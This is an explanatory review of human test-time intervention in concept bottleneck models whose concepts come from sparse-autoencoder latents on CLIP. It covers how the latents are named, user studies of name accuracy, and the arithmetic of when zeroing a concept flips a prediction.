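# Human test-time intervention on concepts in sparse-autoencoder bottleneck models

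## Concept bottlenecks, sparse autoencoders and test-time correction

A concept bottleneck model classifies an input in two steps. It first scores the input on a list of concepts that people can name, such as "bone spur" or "red wing", and then computes the class from those scores alone. A person who notices a wrong score can therefore overwrite it while the model is running and see what the model predicts instead. Researchers call this test-time intervention. It changes one or more concept scores but none of the trained weights.

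In the original concept bottleneck models, people choose the concepts and label the training images with them. A newer version takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that finds recurring patterns inside a pretrained vision model without any labels. The patterns are named afterwards. A person can still set "beach" to zero for a photograph that the model has mistaken for a coastal scene. The central question about these models is how often such an edit changes the prediction in the way the word "beach" implies.

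### Correcting concepts that have true values

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its current form and tested what happens when someone corrects the predicted concepts. The model is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps an image $x$ to $k$ concept values, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and $f$ maps those values to a prediction. Each training example consists of an image, its true concept values $c$ and the correct output $y$. To turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model, Koh et al. resized one layer to $k$ units and added a loss that pulls each unit towards its annotated concept value.

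They fitted the two maps in several ways, and the choice affects editing. An independent bottleneck trains $f$ on the true concept values. A sequential bottleneck trains $g$ first, then trains $f$ on the outputs of $g$. A joint bottleneck trains both at once, with a constant $\lambda$ that weights the concept errors.

The first experiment used 36,369 knee X-ray observations from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows patients who have the disease or are at risk of it. The model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists had graded for each knee. During the test, an oracle made the corrections in place of a radiologist by looking up these annotations. It replaced a predicted value $\hat{c}_j$ with the true value $c_j$, and $f$ ran again. The corrections followed the same order for every X-ray, starting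 with the concept whose correction had helped most on held-out data. Correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

The second experiment used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In the sequential and joint models, $f$ receives a logit for each attribute, an unbounded score that a sigmoid function would turn into a probability. Because no particular logit means "yes" or "no", Koh and colleagues based their corrections on the logits that each attribute had received over the training set. They set the attribute to the 95th percentile of those values if the bird had it and to the 5th percentile if it did not. They corrected related attributes together, so that one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour attribute, and they took the groups in random order. Accuracy rose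 substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected.

Koh and colleagues call the percentile rule ad hoc and suspect that it partly explains why edits helped the sequential and joint models less than the independent one, whose $f$ was trained on zeros and ones. A joint model that passed probabilities to $f$ instead of logits responded better to edits but had a higher error before any editing (22.4% against 19.9%). The bird results are also optimistic, because the oracle never errs and its answers are majority votes over a whole species. The "true" wing colour therefore describes the typical member of the species, which may not match the bird in the picture, and supplying it gives the model a little information about the correct species.

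Even setting concepts to their true values did not always help. A joint X-ray model that gave concept errors little weight ($\lambda = 0.01$) did slightly worse after the oracle corrected its concepts, because its concept units no longer lined up well with their annotations. A related fault is leakage, in which concept values carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, describe leakage as a threat to the reliability of interventions. Koh and colleagues also found that X-ray edits worked less well when $f$ was a single linear layer than when it was a small three-layer network, but they had no explanation for the difference.

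In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tried to make the correction itself simpler. They turned concept scores into on/off values and trained a small set of decision trees to imitate $f$ on them, so a person only has to turn a concept on or off. On a version of the bird data whose backgrounds change between training and test, the trees needed seven rounds of correction to match a linear $f$ after thirty. The method also used the trees to choose which concepts to ask about, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of on/off values.

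### CLIP and the sparse autoencoder

All of this requires annotated concepts, but annotation is expensive and most image collections have never had it. The alternative is to look for concepts that a trained network already represents. Individual neurons are poor candidates because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a classifier relied on that neuron, it would be unclear what setting it to zero was meant to correct.

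One proposed cause is superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features of its data than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, meaning its own combination of neurons. Because there are more directions than neurons, the directions overlap, and each neuron helps represent many features. The features seldom interfere with each other because they are sparse, with most absent from any given input.

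A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. Let $a$ be the vector of $d$ numbers that a vision model computes for an image. The autoencoder has a hidden layer of $h$ units, called latents, where $h$ is usually several times $d$. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes the latents' activations $z$ and a decoder rebuilds $a$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(a - b) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{a} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{h} z_j\, d_j$$

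The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either off or active to some positive degree. The vector $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, the thing that this latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The matrix $W_e$, the offsets $b$ and $b_e$, and the decoder directions all come from training, which minimises

$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{h} z_j$$

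The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total amount of activation, and its weight $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ of the joint bottleneck) sets the trade-off between the two. Some later variants drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations.

The sparsity penalty is meant to make the latents readable. With more latents than dimensions, infinitely many combinations could reconstruct the same $a$, and most would mean nothing to a person. The penalty makes training favour combinations that use few latents. If the vision model builds its activations from a few features per image, the dictionary that reconstructs them with the lowest penalty should have a direction for each feature, and a latent for beaches would no longer have to represent other things too.

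Bricken and colleagues tried training a sparse network from the start, with no autoencoder, but gave it up. A small calculation of theirs shows the difficulty. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and four equally likely inputs, each of which requires a different output. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model gets that case right and guesses among three answers the rest of the time, for an average cross-entropy loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two inputs, the model always guesses between two answers, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, therefore favors the mixed neuron in this example. Squared reconstruction error, which autoencoder training uses, does not necessarily favor mixing.

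The underlying vision model is most often CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space. Given a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each image and its own text, and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched combinations. A photograph of a beach therefore ends up near the words "a photo of a beach". This makes CLIP convenient for bottlenecks, because its image vectors serve many classification tasks without retraining and its text encoder offers a way to name the features a sparse autoencoder finds in those vectors.

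There is good evidence that sparse-autoencoder latents in CLIP are more monosemantic, meaning more focused on a single concept, than CLIP's neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored each unit by the average similarity between images, as measured by a separate vision model and weighted by how strongly the images activate the unit. The best original neuron in each of five CLIP layers scored 0.01. In a BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps only the largest activations, the best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the autoencoder was no wider than the layer, and 1.00 when it was 64 times wider. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which must also rebuild the activations from smaller subsets of its latents, did better at equal width, scoring 0.83 to 0.86 in three of the layers. These scores are for the best units, so they reveal little about typical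 ones. A wider autoencoder also has more chances to contain a high-scoring latent, but this does not explain the gap at equal width. In a study with 71 participants and 1,000 questions, people picked the higher-scoring of two sets of images as the more focused in 79% of cases, ranging from 55.7% when the scores were close to 93.5% when they were far apart.

The score measures whether the images that activate a latent look alike. A latent can score well and still have a misleading name or a surprising effect on the class prediction. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) built a concept bottleneck on CLIP latents. They note that sparsity does not guarantee that a latent matches anything a person would recognise, although in their experiments the latents often did.

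### Correcting a latent that has no true value

To turn the latents into a bottleneck, one trains a linear classifier, the head, on their activations. The score of class $k$ is

$$s_k = \beta_k + \sum_{j=1}^{h} w_{kj}\, z_j$$

where $w_{kj}$ is a learned weight and $\beta_k$ a constant. This is $f(g(x))$ again, with the vision model and the encoder as $g$ and the head as $f$. Fitting the head to whatever the encoder outputs makes it closest to Koh and colleagues' sequential bottleneck, and the head has the linear form that responded less well to their X-ray edits.

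In the knee experiment, a person could copy in an annotated value $c_j$ whose meaning was known before training began. Sparse autoencoder latents have no such annotations, so no dataset records the true activation of latent 3,107 for a photograph. The latent's name is a guess made after training by a person or a program, and anyone who sets "beach" to zero is relying on that guess. Rao and colleagues assign the word whose CLIP text vector lies closest to the decoder direction, while *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a multimodal language model to summarise the images that score highest.

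The scale of an activation is also arbitrary, because multiplying $z_j$ by any positive number $r$ and dividing $d_j$ by the same $r$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Without a constraint, training would shrink activations and lengthen decoder directions, which lowers the penalty without improving the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) therefore fix the length of every dictionary vector. This convention sets the scale, but the activation still does not measure how much of a concept is present. An activation of 2 for "beach" does not mean twice as much beach as an activation of 1, and it does not mean there is more beach than sand when "sand" has an activation of 1.5. Only zero has a fixed meaning, because a latent at zero adds nothing to the reconstruction or to any class score.

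The percentile rule also does not carry over easily to sparse latents. If a latent is active in fewer than 5% of training images, its 5th and 95th percentiles are both zero, so "present" and "absent" would get the same value.

Koh and colleagues judged in advance whether edits were likely to make sense by measuring concept accuracy, the agreement between predicted and true concept values on held-out images. They expected little from interventions on a model where it was low. Sparse autoencoder latents have no concept labels of their own, so the same check needs annotations from another source. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match latents to human-annotated concepts after training and validate the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. Matching several latents to one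 concept worked better than pairing them one to one, an early sign that there may be no single "beach latent". They note that most other evaluations rely on proxies or on looking at examples. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) likewise treats the precise visual meaning of a sparse latent as still to be established, whereas the concepts in an ordinary concept bottleneck are defined beforehand.

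Koh and colleagues were sceptical of recovering concepts after training. When they fitted linear probes to a standard bird classifier to read out the annotated attributes, the probes were wrong about 9% of the time, against 3% for a bottleneck. They added that even a good probe leaves it unclear how to change one concept in the network and nothing else. A sparse-autoencoder bottleneck partly answers that objection. The head reads the latents directly, so setting $z_j$ to zero lowers the score of class $k$ by exactly $w_{kj} z_j$, the latent's contribution, and changes no other latent. But the edit may not remove all the evidence of a beach, or only that evidence. If the latent named "beach" also fires on open sky, the edit removes evidence of sky too. If a second latent also responds to sand and surf, much of the beach evidence remains.

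According to Bricken and colleagues, a useful decomposition must let people interpret both when a feature is active and what changing it does downstream, and the two interpretations should agree. People usually name a feature based on when it is active, but only editing the feature provides evidence of its downstream effects.

### Per-image and model-wide edits

An edit can apply to a single image or to all of them. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) call these local and global edits in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. A local edit is based on looking at one picture. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which uses a bottleneck of labelled concepts, gives a typical example. The model predicted "barbershop" because of a strong value for "a sign that says barbershop", but the picture contained no such sign, and setting that one value to zero corrected the prediction. It would be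 foolish to apply the same edit to every image, since some barbershops do have signs. A global edit, such as "always set beach to zero", suits a concept that should never have counted for the task.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made their global edits to the weights. Their pruning sets $w_{kj}$ to zero for one class, so the concept no longer counts towards that class but still counts towards the others. Setting $z_j$ to zero for every image removes the concept from all classes.

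Their study had real people edit classifiers trained on misleading data. In one case, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, and no test photograph did. Thirty volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to prune. Nobody told them what the misleading cue was or how accuracy changed as they pruned. Over nine such cases, they pruned 3.65 concepts on average and took about 34 seconds per case. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Pruning the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, and retraining on images from the test setting, which the volunteers did not have, raised it to 82.4%.

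People can therefore pick good edits from concept names alone, at least when the names are accurate. In that study the names were almost guaranteed to be accurate, because each concept vector was CLIP's encoding of the phrase on the screen. With a sparse autoencoder, the vector is learned first and named afterwards, so the name may not describe it well. A poor name does more harm in a model-wide edit, because the edit also affects images that the model was already getting right. A person editing a single image can look at it and check whether the new prediction is better.

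## Building a bottleneck from sparse autoencoder latents and naming its concepts

DN-CBM, the discover-then-name model of Rao and colleagues, is an early and simple bottleneck of this kind. Other CLIP-based bottlenecks of the time started with a list of concepts, often one a language model had written for the task, and then tried to detect each concept in CLIP's features. CLIP was not guaranteed to detect these concepts, and some were not visual. DN-CBM instead learns the latents first, then names them, and then trains the head.

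Training does not use the concept names. If the naming rule assigns "cactus" to a latent that activates on sand, the model's accuracy does not change, so high accuracy is not evidence that the names are correct.

### Training the autoencoder

The first step needs images but no labels. Rao and colleagues ran CLIP's image encoder over CC3M, about three million captioned images from the web, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the feature vectors without using the captions. The autoencoder and its loss have the form given earlier, but without the offsets $b$ and $b_e$. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, $a$ has 1,024 numbers and the autoencoder has $h = 8{,}192$ latents, eight for each dimension of $a$.

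Rao and colleagues chose that size by training autoencoders with two, four and eight latents per dimension and five strengths of the sparsity penalty, from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-3}$. They kept the one whose reconstructions gave the best zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. (In zero-shot classification, CLIP picks the class whose name has the text vector closest to the image vector.) It had the largest dictionary and the weakest penalty they tried, which is unsurprising because more latents and a weaker penalty both make it easier to reconstruct the input. But someone editing the model wants few active latents per image, each standing for one recognisable thing, and the search selected for neither property.

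A small dictionary is more likely to represent "beach" and "sky" with the same latent, while a large one is more likely to spread the evidence of a beach over several latents. Rao and colleagues would like to use much larger dictionaries, with hundreds of thousands or millions of latents, mainly to capture finer distinctions.

The same dictionary serves every classification task, so people need to check or correct its concept names only once. Picking a separate autoencoder for each dataset raised accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points.

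### Giving each latent a word

The naming rule compares the decoder direction $d_j$ with the CLIP text vector $T(v)$ of every word $v$ in a vocabulary $V$ and takes the closest:

$$\text{name}_j = \underset{v \in V}{\arg\max}\; \frac{d_j \cdot T(v)}{\lVert d_j \rVert\, \lVert T(v) \rVert}$$

Rao and colleagues mistakenly print "arg min" here, which would give each latent the least fitting word in the vocabulary. They describe choosing the closest text embedding in their text and the highest cosine similarity in a figure caption, but they repeat the mistake in a 2026 summary of the method. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) print the same rule with "arg max" in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*.

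If latent $j$ alone were active, the decoder would output a multiple of $d_j$. The rule therefore finds the word that CLIP would match most closely to an image containing only that latent's concept.

The classifier, however, never uses the decoder. The head takes the activation $z_j$ as input, which the encoder computes, while the name describes the decoder direction $d_j$. Training links the two, because reconstruction works only if a latent tends to fire on images whose features contain something like its direction. But the link is loose, so a word can fit the direction well even if the latent also fires on images unrelated to that word.

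The similarity score is also hard to interpret as a measure of quality. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, so even a correct word can score low. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of around 0.3 within each modality but close to zero between images and captions, unless one first subtracts each modality's mean. Zaigrajew and colleagues, whose autoencoders do have an offset, saw the best matches peak at about 0.15 to 0.2 when they subtracted the offset from the text vectors and rise above 0.42 when they did not. The score therefore depends on preprocessing, although over 95% of the words kept the same best-matching latent either way.

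Zaigrajew and colleagues point out another weakness: the rule always returns a word, even when the best match is poor. They added three checks. The similarity must exceed 0.42, the best word must score at least twice as high as the runner-up, and each latent may keep only its best word. They applied these checks to autoencoders on a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. Of the 6,144 latents in a ReLU autoencoder with a strong sparsity penalty, 97 passed. When they made the dictionary four times as large, only 16 passed. More latents passed in an autoencoder that keeps the 32 largest activations, but the count also fell with the larger dictionary, from 216 to 203.

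These checks reject many good names as well. The vocabulary contained "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so even a clean latent for blue could fail the runner-up test. The counts are too strict to estimate how many names are right, but they provide no evidence that a bigger dictionary produces more latents with unmistakable names.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, found that when an autoencoder learns from images and texts together, many of its latents respond to only one of the two. This undermines naming latents by comparing them with text. When they used such latents to explain a classifier for blonde hair, the leading concepts included "cactus" and "polar bear". DN-CBM trains on images alone, so the result does not apply directly, but it also has to match directions learned from images to vectors learned from text.

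### What the vocabulary leaves out

Rao and colleagues used the 20,000 most frequent English words as their vocabulary. Each name is therefore a single word, and several latents can share it. Two latents that fired on different kinds of bridge both got the name "bridges". When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each latent got the phrase that fitted it. Two "tree" latents became "christmas tree" and "tree in field" in the same way.

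This repair takes little compute because it needs only the text encoder and leaves the latents and the head unchanged. It also helps with editing, because someone who sees "bridges" twice in a list of concepts cannot tell which one to change without looking at the images that activate each latent.

Rao and colleagues also tried removing words. Without the original name, the two bridge latents were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively. The tree latents were named "ornaments" and "branches". When the right word is missing, the rule assigns an associated one, which can look like a model error. A person who saw "lisbon" listed for a photograph of San Francisco might reasonably set it to zero, which would remove true evidence of a bridge.

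These tests involve a few hand-picked pairs. The researchers knew which phrases to add because they had looked at the images, which nobody is likely to do for 8,192 latents. The tests show that a better vocabulary can separate two latents, but not how often a shared or substituted name misleads.

A general vocabulary also contains the names of the classes. The leading concepts for the class "cliff" include "cliffs", and those for "harbor" include "harbor". Rao and colleagues left such words in because their method is meant to work without knowing the classes in advance. But if someone corrects a wrong prediction of "harbor" by setting the concept "harbor" to zero, that comes close to overruling the classifier, and the person learns little about which part of the picture caused the mistake.

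### How many concepts a person has to read

The last step trains the head, which in DN-CBM has no constant term $\beta_k$. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{head}} = \mathrm{CE}(s, y) + \lambda_2 \sum_{k,j} |w_{kj}|$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between the scores and the correct class $y$. For ImageNet, the head has 8,192 weights for each of 1,000 classes, or about 8.2 million. The second term pushes them towards zero. A concept contributes to a class only if its latent is active in the image and its weight for that class is not zero, so a sparse autoencoder and a sparse head both shorten the list of concepts behind a decision.

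Rao and colleagues tried $\lambda_2$ values of 0 (no penalty), 0.1 and 1, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy on each dataset. They did not factor in how many concepts a person would have to read.

DN-CBM's accuracy was good by the standards of 2024, and most other concept bottlenecks did worse on the same CLIP features. With CLIP ResNet-50, it reached 72.9% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's features. On the scene photographs of Places365, DN-CBM scored 53.5% and the linear classifier 53.4%. On the small images of CIFAR-100, they scored 67.5% and 70.3%. With ViT-B/16, a stronger CLIP model, DN-CBM's ImageNet accuracy rose to 79.5%.

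These figures are less meaningful than they seem, because a dense head can do well with almost any concepts. If there are at least as many concepts as feature dimensions, the head can recombine the concepts to recover the original features. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which a dense head on random, untrained concepts matched a black-box model. DN-CBM has 8,192 latents for 1,024 feature dimensions, so it could come close to the linear classifier even if most of its names were wrong.

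A sparse head matters even more to the person making the edit, who has to compare the list of concepts with the picture. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how well people do this. They recruited 125 participants online, most with little knowledge of machine learning, and split them into groups. Three groups saw images with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked each concept as present or absent.

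| Concepts listed | Share of present concepts that people recognised | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

When asked how many concepts they would want in an explanation, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying under 32. Even with eight concepts, participants overlooked more than a quarter of those present in the image, so someone editing under those conditions would sometimes set a concept to zero although it was there. People may well do worse with DN-CBM, because the concepts in this study came from human labels such as "bed" and "sofa", which are easier to check than words an algorithm has attached to latents.

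Sparsity also determines how much a single edit can change the prediction. Suppose the wrong class leads the right one by 2 points. If "beach" adds 3 points to the wrong class and none to the right one, setting "beach" to zero reverses the result. If the lead instead comes from 200 concepts that add 0.01 points each, no single edit will reverse it, and a person would have to judge most of them.

Rao and colleagues measured the length of the list as the average number of concepts needed to reach 90% of the original class score, and found that very short lists reduced accuracy only slightly. De Santis and colleagues later reported much less favourable results. When they trained DN-CBM's head so that about five concepts explained 95% of a decision, its ImageNet accuracy fell to 46.7% with ResNet-50 and 60.2% with ViT-B/16. Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. Under Rao and colleagues'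 measure, a few large positive contributions can reach 90% of the score while many smaller ones cancel out, but De Santis and colleagues add up contributions regardless of sign, so the smaller ones still count.

In their own editing experiment, Rao and colleagues used a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds. Besides applying the penalty, they kept only the five largest weights for each class and set the rest to zero, which left ten concept names to judge.

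### Testing the names

The main evidence that the names are accurate is a user study. Rao and colleagues ranked the 8,192 latents by alignment, meaning the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its assigned word. They drew five latents at random from each of the top 2,000, middle 4,192 and bottom 2,000. For comparison, they added nine of CLIP's own neurons, named by an existing method called CLIP-Dissect and also spread over high, middle and low alignment.

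For each of these 24 units, participants saw the assigned word and twelve images, the four that activated the unit most strongly in each of three datasets. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the word described it. Rao and colleagues circulated the survey internally and received 22 responses.

Participants found the latents clearly more consistent than the neurons and generally rated their names as more accurate. Latents with lower alignment were less consistent. In the bottom group, which makes up about a quarter of the dictionary, some latents did not seem to represent anything recognisable. Others had consistent images but a poor name, which may reflect the limited vocabulary. Low alignment is therefore a useful warning sign for someone choosing an edit, even though the absolute value means little.

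A study of this size can detect a large difference between latents and neurons, but it is too small to estimate how many of the 8,192 names are wrong. More participants would not have helped much, because the study tested too few latents. Even if every participant had approved all five names in one group, 45% of the names in that group could still be bad, since five names drawn at random from such a group would all be good about 5% of the time.

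The design also favours the names somewhat. Seeing the word next to the images may have helped participants find a common theme. The images were the strongest examples for each latent, but a person correcting a mistake will often face a weaker activation, where the latent may be responding to something else. The latents and neurons were also named by different methods, so the comparison of name accuracy reflects both the quality of the units and the quality of the naming.

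A second test used SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs with human labels for 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues replaced the 20,000-word vocabulary with the 102 attributes, dropped poorly aligned latents, and merged latents that received the same attribute by taking their highest activation. They then set a threshold for each attribute on held-out images to decide when it counted as present. The score is the Jaccard index,

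$$J = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

averaged over images and expressed as a percentage. The latents scored 18.3. A baseline that compared each image directly with the text of each attribute, using CLIP and no autoencoder, scored 22.0. An earlier concept-discovery method had reported 15.7 in a similar setting.

All of these scores are low. If a photograph has ten attributes and the model lists ten, of which three are correct, the index is 3/17, or about 18%. The autoencoder accounts for only part of the low scores, since CLIP scored only slightly higher without it. This suggests that the latents keep most of the limited information CLIP provides about these attributes.

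The test provides only indirect evidence about the names a person would see when editing. It used new names for the latents, taken from a short list that suited the images, and it pooled latents that an editor would see one at a time. Neither test changes a latent and checks whether the prediction changes as the latent's name implies. De Santis and colleagues regard such names as hypotheses that are often hard to validate, so they avoid using the latents directly as a bottleneck.

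### Concepts that are missing or out of place

Rao and colleagues found no very fine-grained concepts in their dictionary, such as the parts of a bird's body, and attributed this to the size and nature of CC3M. No latent represents wing colour or beak shape, so a person cannot repeat the corrections that Koh and colleagues made to them. The bird-related concepts in the landbird and waterbird classifier were mostly kinds of bird, such as "sparrow" and "gull". If the model confuses two similar species, there may be no suitable concept to edit.

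Other concepts activate when the thing they name is absent. In one example, DN-CBM misclassified an indoor bus station as an airport terminal, and "plane" was among the leading concepts although the image contained no plane. In another, it classified a lagoon as a natural lake, with "canoeing" as the top concept although there was no canoe. Rao and colleagues suspect that CLIP learned these associations from its training data, where planes and terminals presumably appear together, and they expect any dictionary built on CLIP to inherit them.

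The latent in the bus station example may detect planes and have fired by mistake, or it may be misnamed and detect something that terminals and bus stations share. The difference hardly matters for a per-image edit, because the latent supports the wrong class either way, but it matters a great deal for a model-wide edit, because a latent that detects terminal halls is good evidence in a photograph of an airport.

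## Choosing a concept to edit and setting its new value

Whether setting "plane" to zero would correct the bus station prediction depends on how far "airport terminal" is ahead of "bus station" and how much of that lead comes from "plane". When the head takes the latents directly as input, anyone can calculate both before making the edit.

### When an edit changes the prediction

Let $a$ be the class the model predicts and $b$ the class it is up against. The margin between them is

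$$m = s_a - s_b = (\beta_a - \beta_b) + \sum_{j} (w_{aj} - w_{bj})\, z_j$$

An edit moves the latents in some set $S$ from $z_j$ to new values $z'_j$ and leaves the others alone, so the new margin is

$$m' = m - \sum_{j \in S} (z_j - z'_j)(w_{aj} - w_{bj})$$

Class $b$ overtakes class $a$ when $m'$ falls below zero, which happens when

$$\sum_{j \in S} (z_j - z'_j)(w_{aj} - w_{bj}) > m$$

If there are more than two classes, $b$ must also score higher than the others, and the same calculation shows whether it does. An edit that removes evidence for $a$ can change the prediction to a third class instead of $b$.

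When the edit sets a latent to zero, the latent's term becomes $z_j(w_{aj} - w_{bj})$, the difference between its contributions to the two classes. A latent that contributes equally to both does not affect which class scores higher, however large its contributions are.

The concept names in this example come from Rao and colleagues' landbird and waterbird classifier, but the numbers are invented. The photograph shows a sparrow flying over water, and four latents are active.

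| Latent | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Class supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | 0.125 | 2.0 | 0.25 | Landbird |
| crow | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | Landbird |
| beach | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.60 | Waterbird |
| canoeing | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | Waterbird |

Waterbird scores 0.65 and Landbird 0.30, a margin of 0.35. Someone comparing the list with the picture would probably notice "canoeing" first, because there is no canoe. Setting "canoeing" to zero leaves Waterbird ahead by 0.60 to 0.30, so the prediction stays wrong. Setting "beach" to zero instead removes 0.60 from Waterbird's score, more than the margin, and Landbird wins by 0.30 to 0.05.

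The concept "crow" is also wrong, since the bird is a sparrow, but setting it to zero would increase Waterbird's lead to 0.40. Correcting a concept to match the picture can therefore make the prediction worse.

"Beach" raises a different problem, because the photograph may well contain one. If it does, a person who sets the concept to zero is deciding that scenery should not count in identifying the bird, rather than correcting a detection error. Koh and colleagues' oracle could not make such an edit, since it only replaced predicted values with true ones. This kind of decision is a reason to make the edit model-wide.

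A latent's name may be wrong even if editing it corrects the prediction. If the "beach" latent actually responded to open sky, the result would still be 0.05 against 0.30.

Corrections are also easy if the number of edits is unlimited. DN-CBM's head has no constant terms, so as long as one active latent favours $b$ over $a$, setting every latent that favours $a$ to zero will put $b$ ahead. It is still an open question whether a person who chooses latents by name will pick the right ones, and only a few.

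### Ranking the candidates

A computer can suggest which concepts to check first. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of choosing these concepts against picking them at random. The concepts in that paper are annotated, so each predicted value $\hat{c}_i$ is the probability that concept $i$ is present, and a correction replaces it with the true value, 0 or 1.

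| Ranking | Concept to correct first | What the ranking needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The one whose predicted value is furthest from its true value | True concept values |
| Uncertainty | The one whose probability is closest to 0.5 | Concept probabilities |
| Expected change | The one whose correction should change the class probabilities most | Concept probabilities, and values for "absent" and "present" |
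| Expected drop in uncertainty | The one whose correction should make the class prediction most certain | The same |
| Contribution | The one with the largest contributions, ignoring sign and added over all classes | Concept values and the head's weights |

The expected change is an average over the two possible answers:

$$(1-\hat{c}_i)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i=0} \,\Vert\, \hat{y}\big) + \hat{c}_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i=1} \,\Vert\, \hat{y}\big)$$

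Here $\hat{y}$ is the current set of class probabilities, $\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i=0}$ is the set that results if the concept turns out to be absent, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ.

On the bird photographs, halving the classification error took 43 corrected concepts with random choice but only 12 with the uncertainty ranking. The loss ranking did very well everywhere, but it requires the answers in advance, and Shin and colleagues include it only to show what a better ranking might achieve. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with concepts annotated by experts, expected change did best, though its advantage over random choice was smaller.

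The order of the rankings changed with the setup. When one correction covered a whole group of related bird attributes, the uncertainty ranking halved the error after 7 of the 28 groups were corrected, compared with 11 for random choice, while the contribution ranking did no better than random. Ranking by the expected drop in uncertainty did worse than random when the head had been trained on predicted concept values, as it is in a sparse-autoencoder bottleneck model. On SkinCon, correcting concepts in models trained that way raised the error under every ranking, so a good ranking cannot make up for a head that predicts worse after corrections.

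Of these rankings, only contribution works directly on latents. The others need a concept's true value or its probability, and an activation is neither, so an activation of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance that the image shows a beach. Shin and colleagues' models output concept probabilities because they were trained on images whose concepts people had labelled. The uncertainty ranking therefore also depends on annotations, although it needs none for the image being corrected.

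Weakly active latents usually contribute little. In the sparrow example, treating weak activation as a sign of doubt would direct the person to "canoeing" and "crow", the two latents that matter least. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses the uncertainty ranking in bottlenecks without concept labels. But its concept scores are products of CLIP's image and text vectors, and no particular value of such a product marks the point of greatest doubt.

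The contribution ranking can also favor a latent that has no effect on the margin between the classes. Suppose the sparrow photograph also activated a latent called "wings" at 0.30, with a weight of 2.0 for both classes. It would add 0.60 to each score and top the ranking with a total of 1.20, but setting it to zero would not change the margin.

Shen and colleagues tested a version that avoids this problem. For a linear head, they ranked concepts by how much the size of each concept's contribution varies from class to class, so "wings" would come last. On the bird photographs, correcting the concepts this ranking suggested improved the linear head much less than correcting the concepts their decision trees suggested. They also tested the ranking on news articles and restaurant reviews, after three doctoral students had annotated the concepts in a small set of misclassified texts. There it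 did worse than choosing concepts at random.

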